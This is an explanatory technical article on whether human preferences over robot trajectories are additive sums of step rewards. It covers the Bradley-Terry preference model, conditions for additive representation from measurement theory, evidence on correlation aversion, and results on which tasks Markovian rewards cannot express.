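# Non-additive human preferences over trajectories and the partial-return assumption

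## What does it mean to treat a preference over behaviour as a sum?

The partial-return assumption is a hypothesis about how people compare stretches of behaviour. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. The assumption is that each step of a clip has a number, and the person tends to pick the clip whose numbers have the larger sum. Engineers who train AI systems on human comparisons widely rely on this assumption, largely because it makes training simple, but people's preferences may not have that form. A preference is additive if a sum of terms, one per step, can represent it and no term depends on the other steps, and non-additive if the value of one step depends on what happens at another.

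### Rewards, returns and comparisons

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

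A reward is a number for one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory. Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying the reward k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework, the reward depends only on the current state and action (and, in some definitions, the next state). Such a reward is called Markovian, while one that also depends on earlier steps is called non-Markovian.

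For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. People can recognise when the robot does this well, but it is unclear how to express that as a function of its sensor readings. The researchers therefore had human raters watch pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and say which they preferred. While the agent kept acting and the raters kept comparing, a neural network, the reward model, adjusted its step-by-step rewards to fit the raters' choices, and the agent trained on those rewards. The average comparison took a rater three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

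The rater judges a whole clip, but the learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. Adding up the step rewards connects the two by giving a single score for the clip.

### The standard formula

Take a segment A with n steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of the rewards inside it the partial return:

R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

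The standard preference model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to another segment B:

Pr(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in partial returns. Two segments with equal sums each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one segment's sum is higher by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by five points, its chance is 99.3%. The general form is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

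Fitting the reward model means choosing r so that the choices people made are as probable as possible. If a rater picks A over B and the model had given A only a 60% chance, fitting raises the reward of every step in A and lowers the reward of every step in B, by the same amount per step, even though the rater only compared the two clips as wholes.

Christiano and colleagues were not the first to learn from comparisons of trajectories, but they gave the influential demonstration with deep neural networks, and the formula is still the default. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train robot arms. *PrefMoE* (2026) adopts it "following prior work", *UBP2* (2026) fits its reward model with it, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common choice. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) still presents it as the background to the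 field, although its own reward model scores a pooled summary of the whole segment. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) does not assume the formula, but states that most of the literature on preference-based reinforcement learning has done so.

The formula's wide use is poor evidence that it describes people, because in many experiments no person compares anything. In the simulated tasks of Ni and colleagues, a script replaces the human rater and selects whichever segment earned more reward in the simulator. Their best variant averaged 97% success over six tasks, but this cannot show whether humans add up rewards, because the script does so by construction. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* that the Bradley-Terry model generates their artificial labels but that their learner does not assume it. The 2017 experiments did use human raters, and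 the method worked, but a clip of one or two seconds leaves little room for a late moment to depend on an early one.

### A cup and a coffee

In a simple example, a robot takes exactly two actions, each either P (place a cup) or C (pour coffee). The person watching assigns these values to the four possible trajectories: 10 to PC (a cup, then coffee in it), 0 to PP (two cups and no coffee), −5 to CP (coffee on the table, then a cup), and −10 to CC (coffee on the table twice).

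Attaching one fixed reward to each action can't produce these values. PP is worth 0, so P must earn 0, and CC is worth −10, so C must earn −5. PC and CP then both total −5, which is right for CP but 15 points too low for PC. No other rewards can match both values, because PC and CP contain the same two actions and so always get the same total. The standard formula would therefore give the cup of coffee (PC) and the puddle with a cup beside it (CP) each a 50% chance of being preferred.

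Now let the reward depend on whether a cup is already in place. Pouring with no cup earns −5, pouring into a cup earns 10, and placing a cup earns 0 whether or not one is there already. The sums come out exactly right:

| Trajectory | Value | Reward for first action | Reward for second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| PP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CP | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| CC | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The person's values are the same in both attempts, and both attempts add up two numbers. Only the information behind each number has changed.

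### Four claims in one formula

The standard formula combines four assumptions about the person, which can fail separately: that they value a segment as a sum over its steps, that each term depends only on the current step, that all steps weigh the same, and that nothing outside the segment counts.

The claim that each term depends only on the current step is the one that fails when the reward attaches to actions alone. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) question this claim in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* because a person watches a clip in order, so earlier events can affect how they judge later ones. In their version, each reward also depends on a hidden state, a running record that every new step updates. This record may represent something in the environment that the official state leaves out, or something in the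 viewer, such as mood. In one of their test tasks, which has the same structure as the coffee example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has picked up a key first, but the state records only the agent's position.

So whether a reward is Markovian depends on how the designer describes the state. The rewards in the table are Markovian if the robot's state records the cup, but they depend on history if it records only the position of the robot's arm. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for this by making the reward in their Atari games depend on the last four observations. In a footnote, they also suggest a reward over the whole sequence of observations for environments where the agent cannot see everything that matters.

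The sum also assumes that every step counts equally. The formula does not discount, so, as Christiano and colleagues note, it treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubt equal weighting because people respond strongly to remarkable moments. They multiply each reward by a weight that depends on the entire segment, and let the reward depend on everything up to that step. The standard formula is the special case in which every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action.

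Weighting steps differently by position alone would not make the action-only reward fit these preferences. If an action's reward can differ between the first and second steps, PC and CP no longer have to tie. But the person prefers PC to PP, so C must have the higher reward as the second action. They also prefer CP to CC, which requires P to have the higher reward there, so no assignment of rewards by action and position satisfies both preferences.

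Partial return also ignores what happens outside the clip. Consider two clips of a single action. In one, the robot places a cup on an empty table. In the other, it places a second cup when one is already there. Under the rewards from the table, which are correct for complete trajectories, both clips have a partial return of 0, so the formula predicts an even split. But a person could easily prefer the first, because there the robot has made a good coffee possible, while in the second it has passed up the chance to pour one. Knox and colleagues object that partial return leaves out the values of the clip's first and last states, meaning the return expected from those states onward. They propose a model based on regret, which is the expected return that the clip's actions gave up. Assmus and colleagues add an estimate of what will follow the last step to the rewards inside the clip. The problem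 disappears when people compare complete trajectories from the same starting point, at least where chance plays no part, because no earlier or later events differ between them.

### Why the sum alone rules nothing out

Of the four claims, the one that gives the assumption its name has no content by itself. Let G be any score over trajectories, however strongly its parts interact. Score the unfinished trajectories too, with G = 0 before anything has happened, and define the reward at step t as the increment:

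rₜ = G(first t steps) − G(first t−1 steps)

When these differences are added up over a trajectory of n steps, each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the intermediate scores cancel and leave G(all n steps). Any score can therefore be written as a sum of step rewards, provided that each reward may depend on the history so far.

If the person has scored only complete trajectories, the unfinished ones can be given any values, because those values cancel in the sum. In the coffee example, setting G(P) = 0 and G(C) = −5 reproduces the rewards in the table. Setting both to 0 gives the first action a reward of 0 and the second the trajectory's whole value (10, 0, −5 or −10). Both sets of rewards add up to the person's values for complete trajectories, so those values give no reason to prefer one set over the other.

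Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove a version of this for language model answers in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each step is one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the reward model scores an answer using a learned numerical representation of it. As long as that representation keeps different beginnings of answers distinct, requiring a sum adds no constraint, because every score the representation can support is also a sum of per-token terms, each depending on the answer up to that point.

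Increments also have practical uses. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the final return at every step and rewards each step with the difference between consecutive predictions, so the agent does not have to wait until the end to learn what helped. Early and colleagues tried the same subtraction on a network trained only to predict whole returns. The step rewards were often poor, since a network can predict the total correctly without dividing it sensibly among the steps.

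The argument holds only for trajectories that end. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* explains that rewards and scores over histories are equivalent over a finite horizon, but that over an infinite one some bounded scores have no corresponding reward function. The argument also assumes that a score G exists. Dong and colleagues give a case from pooled human judgements where none does. Among three answers, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. Under the logistic formula, each winner's score must exceed the loser's by log 2, or about 0.69. For any score, the gaps around this cycle must sum to zero, but these sum to 3 log 2, so no score fits, additive or otherwise.

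If a score exists, the partial-return assumption constrains people's preferences only by limiting what each term in the sum may depend on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a study of which tasks Markovian rewards can capture, deliberately keeps to those limits. It accepts that history-based rewards are worth studying, but notes that they raise the question of whether the state must also change to keep the process Markovian. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether it has already placed a cup will not learn when to pour, even if the reward takes the cup into account.

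Limiting how rewards can depend on the history also has a practical benefit. A task of twenty steps with two possible actions has 1,048,576 trajectories. If rewards may depend on the history in any way, each trajectory can have a value unrelated to the others, and the learner can infer nothing about the rest from comparisons among some of them. If the reward depends only on the action, the learner has two numbers to learn, or four if the reward also depends on the cup.

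## What must hold for a preference over sequences to be a sum?

Preferences over sequences x = (x₁, …, xₙ) are additive, with each term depending only on its own step, if there are functions V₁, …, Vₙ such that the person prefers x to y exactly when

V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) > V₁(y₁) + … + Vₙ(yₙ)

Each position may have its own function, so this is looser than the standard formula, which uses the same reward function at every step. In the 1960s, economists and mathematical psychologists worked out the conditions a person's choices must meet for such functions to exist.

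### Independence between steps

Preferential independence means that if two sequences have the same option at one time, replacing it with another option in both never changes the person's preference between them. The ranking of options at some times therefore does not depend on what is fixed at the others. Every additive preference has this property, because the shared option contributes the same term to both sums and cancels out. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, calls the property coordinate independence and notes that it also goes by "additivity", "strong separability" and "the sure-thing principle".

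The cup-and-coffee preferences violate this condition. The better second action is pouring coffee (C) after placing a cup (P), but P after C. Because of this reversal, no sum of rewards can fit the preferences, even with a different reward for each action at each time. The reversal does not depend on the sizes of the values, so no rescaling of the person's scores can remove it.

Some interactions disappear with rescaling. Suppose a robot does two jobs, each carelessly or carefully, and each careful job doubles the value of the result. The four possible values are 1, 2, 2 and 4. These values are not sums of separate scores for each job, because a careful second job adds 1 after a careless first job and 2 after a careful one. But their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are sums with one point for each careful job. Both sets of numbers put the four trajectories in the same order, so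 the person's ranking is additive even though the original score is a product.

### Why two steps need an extra condition

With two steps and two options at each, preferential independence is enough for an additive ranking. With more options it can fall short. Imagine that a robot cleans a kitchen and then a bathroom, and someone scores the results like this:

| | Bad bathroom | Adequate bathroom | Good bathroom |
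|---|---|---|---|
| Bad kitchen | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Adequate kitchen | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Good kitchen | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A cleaner kitchen is better whatever the bathroom is like, and vice versa, so independence holds. But suppose the ranking came from a sum K + B, with K for the kitchen and B for the bathroom. The two scores of 1 and the two scores of 4 would require:

K(bad) + B(adequate) = K(adequate) + B(bad)
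K(adequate) + B(good) = K(good) + B(adequate)

Adding these equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives K(bad) + B(good) = K(good) + B(bad). The person should therefore be indifferent between a bad kitchen with a good bathroom and a good kitchen with a bad bathroom. The table gives them 3 and 2, so no sum can produce this ranking.

The rule that the first two ties must imply the last one is called the Thomsen condition. It comes from a geometric theorem that *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983, first published in 1960) applied to preferences. Each combination of two components can be drawn as a point in a plane crossed by vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves. An additive representation exists if some continuous distortion of the plane turns each of these three families into parallel straight lines. When it does, a path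 that follows the lines and curves around a point closes into a hexagon.

When three or more components matter to the person, Debreu's theorem needs no such extra condition. If the options at each time vary without gaps, preferences have a continuous additive representation exactly when they are complete, transitive, continuous and preferentially independent. The functions being summed are unique apart from their zero points and a common unit.

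A third component makes the difference because it can serve as a measuring rod. Let the robot also clean a hallway, and find an improvement in the hallway that exactly makes up for the kitchen dropping from adequate to bad. By independence, it does so whatever the bathroom is like. Since the first tie trades an adequate kitchen for an adequate bathroom, the same improvement also makes up for the bathroom dropping from adequate to bad, whatever the kitchen is like. The person must then be indifferent between all of these:

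1. Bad kitchen, good bathroom, improved hallway
2. Adequate kitchen, good bathroom, original hallway
3. Good kitchen, adequate bathroom, original hallway
4. Good kitchen, bad bathroom, improved hallway

The top and bottom rows share the improved hallway, so by independence we can drop it, which leaves the tie that the Thomsen condition requires.

This proof requires that there be a hallway improvement of exactly the right size. This requirement, called solvability, is a strong one for a robot with only a few discrete actions. *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on All Components* gives an example in which only two components are solvable and independence no longer implies the Thomsen condition.

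In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an algebraic theory for two components called simultaneous conjoint measurement. As *Fundamental Measurement* recounts, the physicist Norman Campbell had argued in 1920 that only properties that can be physically added, such as length and weight, allow perfect measurement. Luce and Tukey showed that an ordering of pairs can be enough to measure both components on a common scale. They assume a complete and transitive ordering, solvability, and a version of the Thomsen condition that replaces the ties with "at least as good as". They also assume that no difference is infinitely larger than another, so that enough small improvements always outweigh a large one. Wakker shows that the algebraic approach covers every case that Debreu's does and some others, such as components that take only the values 1, 2 and 3.

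These theorems assume that any option at one time can be combined with any option at another, but trajectories do not always allow this. If the robot's state records the cup, "pour into a cup" can follow P but not C. The swap that exposed the reversal is then impossible, so rewards based on that state could fit the person's values.

### From sums to discounted sums

Debreu's functions can differ arbitrarily from one time to the next. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over consumption in an infinite future and showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least in broad classes of cases. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the conditions that lead to a discounted sum:

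u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with 0 < ρ < 1

Apart from technical conditions, three conditions must hold for a preference over sequences to be representable as a sum. Sensitivity means that what happens in the first period can affect the preference. Initial-tradeoff independence means that the ranking of options for the first two periods doesn't depend on what happens from the third period on. Stationarity means that if two sequences begin with the same outcome, deleting that outcome from both and moving the rest one period earlier doesn't change the person's preference between them.

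The additive form depends mostly on stationarity, which extends the independence of the first two periods to every later pair of neighbouring periods. Stationarity also makes the ranking of futures that start tomorrow the same as the ranking of futures that start today. Additive functions are unique up to a choice of unit and zero, so tomorrow's functions must be rescaled copies of today's, with scaling factor ρ.

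Koopmans's original analysis did not specify which sequences the person ranks, and its axioms turned out to force u to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues allow unbounded u by limiting the sequences. Each sequence must be exactly as good as some constant sequence, and the part of it that lies far enough in the future must have little effect on preferences.

People often violate stationarity, and economists have responded with other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting. Those models still add up one term per period, so preferences can violate stationarity and still be additive. The standard formula for comparing clips doesn't discount, so it needs a different condition. Additive preferences can use the same function at every step exactly when swapping what happens at any two times leaves the person indifferent. The coffee drinker, who values PC at 10 and CP at −5, also violates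 this condition.

### Gambles over sequences

When an agent's actions have uncertain results, it chooses between gambles over trajectories, which reinforcement learning ranks by expected return. The size of each trajectory's return then matters, as well as the order of the returns. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a person ranks gambles by the expected value of a utility function that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. Replacing that function with its logarithm would keep the order of the trajectories but can change the order of the gambles.

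Peter Fishburn gave the matching condition for sums in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). The condition, additive independence, requires indifference between certain gambles that offer the same chances at each time. In the coffee example, one gamble gives PP or CC with equal probability, and the other gives PC or CP. P and C are equally likely at each step in both gambles, which differ only in which actions occur together. If utility were a sum, both gambles would have the same expected utility. The first averages −5 and the second 2.5, so additive independence fails.

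The robot with two careful or careless jobs also fails this condition if the values 1, 2, 2 and 4 are utilities. An even gamble between the worst and best trajectories averages 2.5, while one between the two middle trajectories averages 2. So a preference can be additive over sequences that are certain to occur but not over gambles. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that preferences over gambles can have this multiplicative form even when they don't depend on the past, and that a sum requires a stronger axiom.

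Correlation aversion is one failure of additive independence that economists have measured. Suppose someone will receive either €5 or €10 today, and again in four weeks. A correlation-averse person prefers being sure of one high payment and one low payment to an even chance of two high payments or two low ones. The simplest models of this preference apply a concave function to a sum. If four sequences have sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2 and the person's utility is the square root of the sum, the two middle sequences have an average utility of 1 and the two extremes about 0.71. When there is no risk, the ranking of sequences is still additive.

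Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, used a model of this kind with a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. In one task, participants chose between a lottery that always paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on another, and a lottery that paid either two large amounts or two small ones. Other tasks measured ordinary risk aversion and discounting, which would otherwise distort the result. The model raises the discounted sum to the power 1 − η, so utility is additive when η = 0. The researchers estimated η at 0.32 and rejected the additive form. For a lottery with an even chance of paying 3,850 kroner twice or 100 kroner twice, they estimated the total cost of the risk across both payments at 1,522 kroner, of which 612 came from correlation aversion.

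*Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (Rohde and Yu, 2022) reports a smaller and less uniform effect. In its experiment, 256 students gave the amount today that they valued as much as each lottery over two dates, without comparing kinds of correlation directly. On average, they valued negatively correlated payments more than positively correlated ones, by 6–8% of the value of independent payments. Depending on the dates, 31–38% preferred independence to positive correlation, 40–43% were neutral and 21–27% preferred positive correlation. Some of the neutral students may have had weak preferences that the method missed, because the amounts on offer rose in steps of about a euro and the average effect was no larger than that. *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2022) also reports strong evidence of correlation aversion from a separate experiment.

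These results are evidence against discounted expected utility, but they don't prove that people value sequences non-additively. Rohde and Yu show that distorted probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose someone adds up the euros but gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. An even chance of €20 or €10 in total is then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = €14 to them, less than the certain €15 from one high and one low payment. Most of the students also had different attitudes to positive and negative correlation, which no utility function over sequences can explain if people maximise its expected value. All three experiments concerned money, so they are weak evidence about how strongly the steps of a robot's behaviour interact.

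### Testing comparisons for interaction

Asking people to choose between the clips PC and PP, and between CC and CP, tests independence directly. Within each pair, only the second action differs. If the clips' scores are additive and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores, people must choose C as the second action equally often in both pairs. Under the standard formula with the coffee values, they would instead choose it more than 99.9% of the time after P and 0.7% of the time after C.

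A single answer to each question is not enough to tell a real reversal from noise. Someone who always prefers C as the second action but gives the wrong answer one time in five will contradict themselves across the two pairs 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the questions are repeated, this person will still pick C about 80% of the time in each pair, while someone whose preference really reverses will pick C more than half the time in one pair and less than half the time in the other. Wakker credits Jean-Claude Falmagne with bringing probabilistic choices into conjoint measurement in 1976 to deal with this kind of error.

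An interaction that doesn't reverse a preference is harder to establish. Suppose two careless jobs have a value of 1, one careless and one careful job have a value of 2, and two careful jobs have a value of 4. The standard formula then predicts that people will choose a careful second job over a careless one 73% of the time after a careless first job and 88% of the time after a careful one. But someone with additive scores could choose at the same rates if they told good trajectories apart more reliably than poor ones.

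Assuming the wrong link function, the formula that turns score differences into probabilities, can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose two improvements are worth 2 points each, their values are additive, and raters follow the logistic formula except that they pick at random 10% of the time. Each improvement alone beats the original trajectory in 84.3% of comparisons, and both together beat it in 93.4%. An analyst who ignores the random picks would infer scores of 1.68 for each improvement and 2.65 for both together, which is 0.71 less than the sum of the separate scores. The error can also be in the other direction. If raters' errors follow a normal distribution and each improvement is worth one standard deviation, the win rates are 84.1% and 97.7%. An analyst who assumes the logistic formula would then infer 1.67 for each improvement and 3.76 for both together, which is 0.42 more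 than the sum.

Neither mistake can produce a reversal, since the trajectory with the higher score is still more likely to be chosen under both links. Estimates of weaker interactions depend on the noise model. Andersen and colleagues, for example, gave each of their three tasks its own noise parameter, and in the correlation task they divided utility differences by the range of utilities in each pair of lotteries.

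A ranking can satisfy independence and still not be additive. Wakker gives an example in which a person ranks all 27 options that have three components, each taking the value −1, 0 or 1. The ranking never violates independence, yet no sum fits it. The person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If a sum fit the ranking, each indifference would be an equation, and adding the two would imply indifference between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). But the person prefers (1, 0, 0). The steps in the third component are too coarse to measure differences in the other two.

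The conditions that guarantee additivity for any finite set of options form an infinite list. For a particular set of comparisons, it is more practical to treat each choice as implying that one sum is larger than another, and have a computer check whether any step values satisfy all the inequalities at once. Real raters contradict themselves, so almost any large dataset will fail this check. Researchers then have to test whether a model with interactions predicts new comparisons better than an additive one, and whether it still does when both models can adjust the link function.

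## Which preferences can no step-by-step reward express?

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Rewards that depend on the whole history can reproduce any score over finite trajectories, so most research on the hypothesis is about what Markovian rewards can express.

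Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviours in the same order. The question is then which orders a Markovian reward function can express.

### The axioms behind summed rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a preference between gambles whose outcomes are finite histories. They start from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

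- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

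The independence axiom applies to the branches of a gamble, not to the steps of a sequence as preferential independence does. A person who satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of a utility function u defined on histories. The reward for a new step is then the change in u, but the agent may need to remember the entire past to compute it.

A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Write t·A for the history A with the step t added at the start. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

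u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them, but can't reverse it. If γ(t) = 1 and a coin toss decides between A and B, the person must not care which of the two histories would begin with the extra step.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when

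u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some reward r that depends only on the current step. The discount can differ from step to step, so the theorem covers discounted and undiscounted sums as well as tasks that end.

The coffee preferences fail the fifth axiom, because the first action reverses the preference between pouring and placing a cup as the second.

Psychologists have documented many ways people violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational behaviour does not refute the hypothesis. This reply is less helpful for learning from human comparisons, because people's choices are the evidence about the goal and any irrationality in them enters the training data.

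### How much the past may matter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add three successively stronger axioms to the original four. The weakest, memorylessness, requires that the ranking of possible futures from a state not depend on how the agent got there. It forbids the coffee preferences if the state does not record the cup. The resulting utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0

They call a decision process with this structure an affine-reward MDP (Markov decision process). Each step has a reward and a multiplier, which scales the value of everything that follows and can exceed 1.

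Suppose a kitchen robot first either wipes the counter or sharpens a knife, and then chops vegetables either carelessly or carefully. Wiping is worth 1 and leaves later values unchanged. Sharpening is worth 0 but quadruples the value of what follows. Careless chopping is worth 1 and careful chopping is worth 2.

| | Careless chopping | Careful chopping |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the counter | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
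| Sharpen the knife | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 |

Careful chopping is better after either first step, so these preferences are memoryless. Wiping alone beats sharpening alone, and careful chopping alone beats careless chopping alone, yet sharpening followed by careless chopping beats wiping followed by careful chopping. Ordinary summed rewards can't produce these preferences, because the two better parts always have a larger sum than the two worse parts.

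Under the additivity axiom, replacing the past in one branch of a gamble must leave the person's choice between gambles unchanged, so the past can't affect even the strength of a preference about the future. Every multiplier is then 1, which gives the undiscounted sum used in the standard formula for comparing clips. Bowling and colleagues show that the additivity axiom is equivalent to their own axiom with γ = 1 at every step.

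Path-obliviousness is even stricter: only the first and last states matter. The utility is φ(last state) − φ(first state), where φ assigns each state a number called its potential. A person with such preferences is indifferent between a robot that pours coffee neatly and one that spills it and mops it up, if the kitchen ends up in the same state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and tennis fit this description, but gymnastics and diving do not, because the way the athlete performs matters.

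### Rankings that no reward can reproduce

David Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who knows the environment and wants to convey a task to an agent through rewards. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward function can express.

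Their counterexample for trajectories has two states and two actions. In a household version, a robot wipes the kitchen and then the bathroom, using a red or a blue cloth in each. The person wants it to use different cloths in the two rooms, but doesn't care which goes where. No reward based on the room and the cloth can express this preference. Together, the two good trajectories (red then blue, blue then red) contain the same four combinations of room and cloth as the two bad ones (red twice, blue twice). Both pairs therefore have the same total return, so at least one good trajectory has a return no higher than that of a bad one. Discounting doesn't help, because the robot always wipes each room at the same step.

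A similar problem arises if the agent can move left, right, up or down on a grid, but must always move in the same direction. Four policies are then acceptable, one for each direction. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markovian reward makes exactly these four policies best.

Whether these failures occur depends on how a task is defined. If the task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other always works. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, object that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A model of human comparisons has to get the ranking right in any case, because the ranking is what it predicts.

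Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or proves that none exists. For trajectories, it uses a linear program to solve the inequalities that the comparisons imply. For policies, it does the same with the expected, discounted number of times each policy takes each action in each state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes the list of comparisons, and a complete ranking of trajectories with twenty two-way choices has over a million entries. The designer also has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

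The researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no suitable reward existed for some of the sets. The share of sets with a suitable reward was higher when acceptable policies only had to beat the unacceptable ones than when they all had to be equally good. That share fell as the policies within a set became more different from each other. These results do not estimate how often human goals are inexpressible, because the sets were generated at random rather than sampled from what people want.

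### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that people might care about. The first involves several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for speed. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on these functions only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving safety absolute priority, maximising whichever objective is doing worst, and maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety. Suppose a robot can serve Alice or Bob at each of two steps, and the designer wants the worse-served person to do as well as possible. The robot should serve second whoever it didn't serve first, so the right choice depends on its earlier one, as with the two cloths.

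Markovian rewards also cannot express some attitudes to risk. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markovian reward functions that rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way have returns that differ only in unit and zero point. So no Markovian reward has a return that is the logarithm or square root of another non-trivial reward's return, although economists use such functions to represent risk aversion. The model that Andersen and colleagues fitted to Danish adults applies a similar transformation, raising a discounted sum to the power 0.68.

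In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first reward.

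The theorem about risk has an exception for tree-shaped environments, where there is only one way to reach each state. A Markovian reward can express any transformation of the return in these environments, because the state identifies the history. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because constructing the reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

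Their last family, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the agent may be instructed to always remain able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly, but to write it the designer would have to work out every state from which return is possible. Except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in all environments.

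### Combining goals with different discount rates

History can also start to matter when someone combines goals that do not themselves depend on it. In an example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent works or plays each day. Play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted returns:

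| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose that each goal and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. Suppose also that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every goal does. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. One day's delay multiplies the play part by 0.5 and the work part by 0.9, and no single discount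 factor for the total can match both. A Markovian combination is possible if all the goals have the same discount factor.

The proposed solution multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor at every step, so the weights depend on the past. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. This takes only one extra number per goal, but the agent must follow its first day's preferences forever. Pitis considers that a strong argument against insisting on dynamic consistency over long periods.

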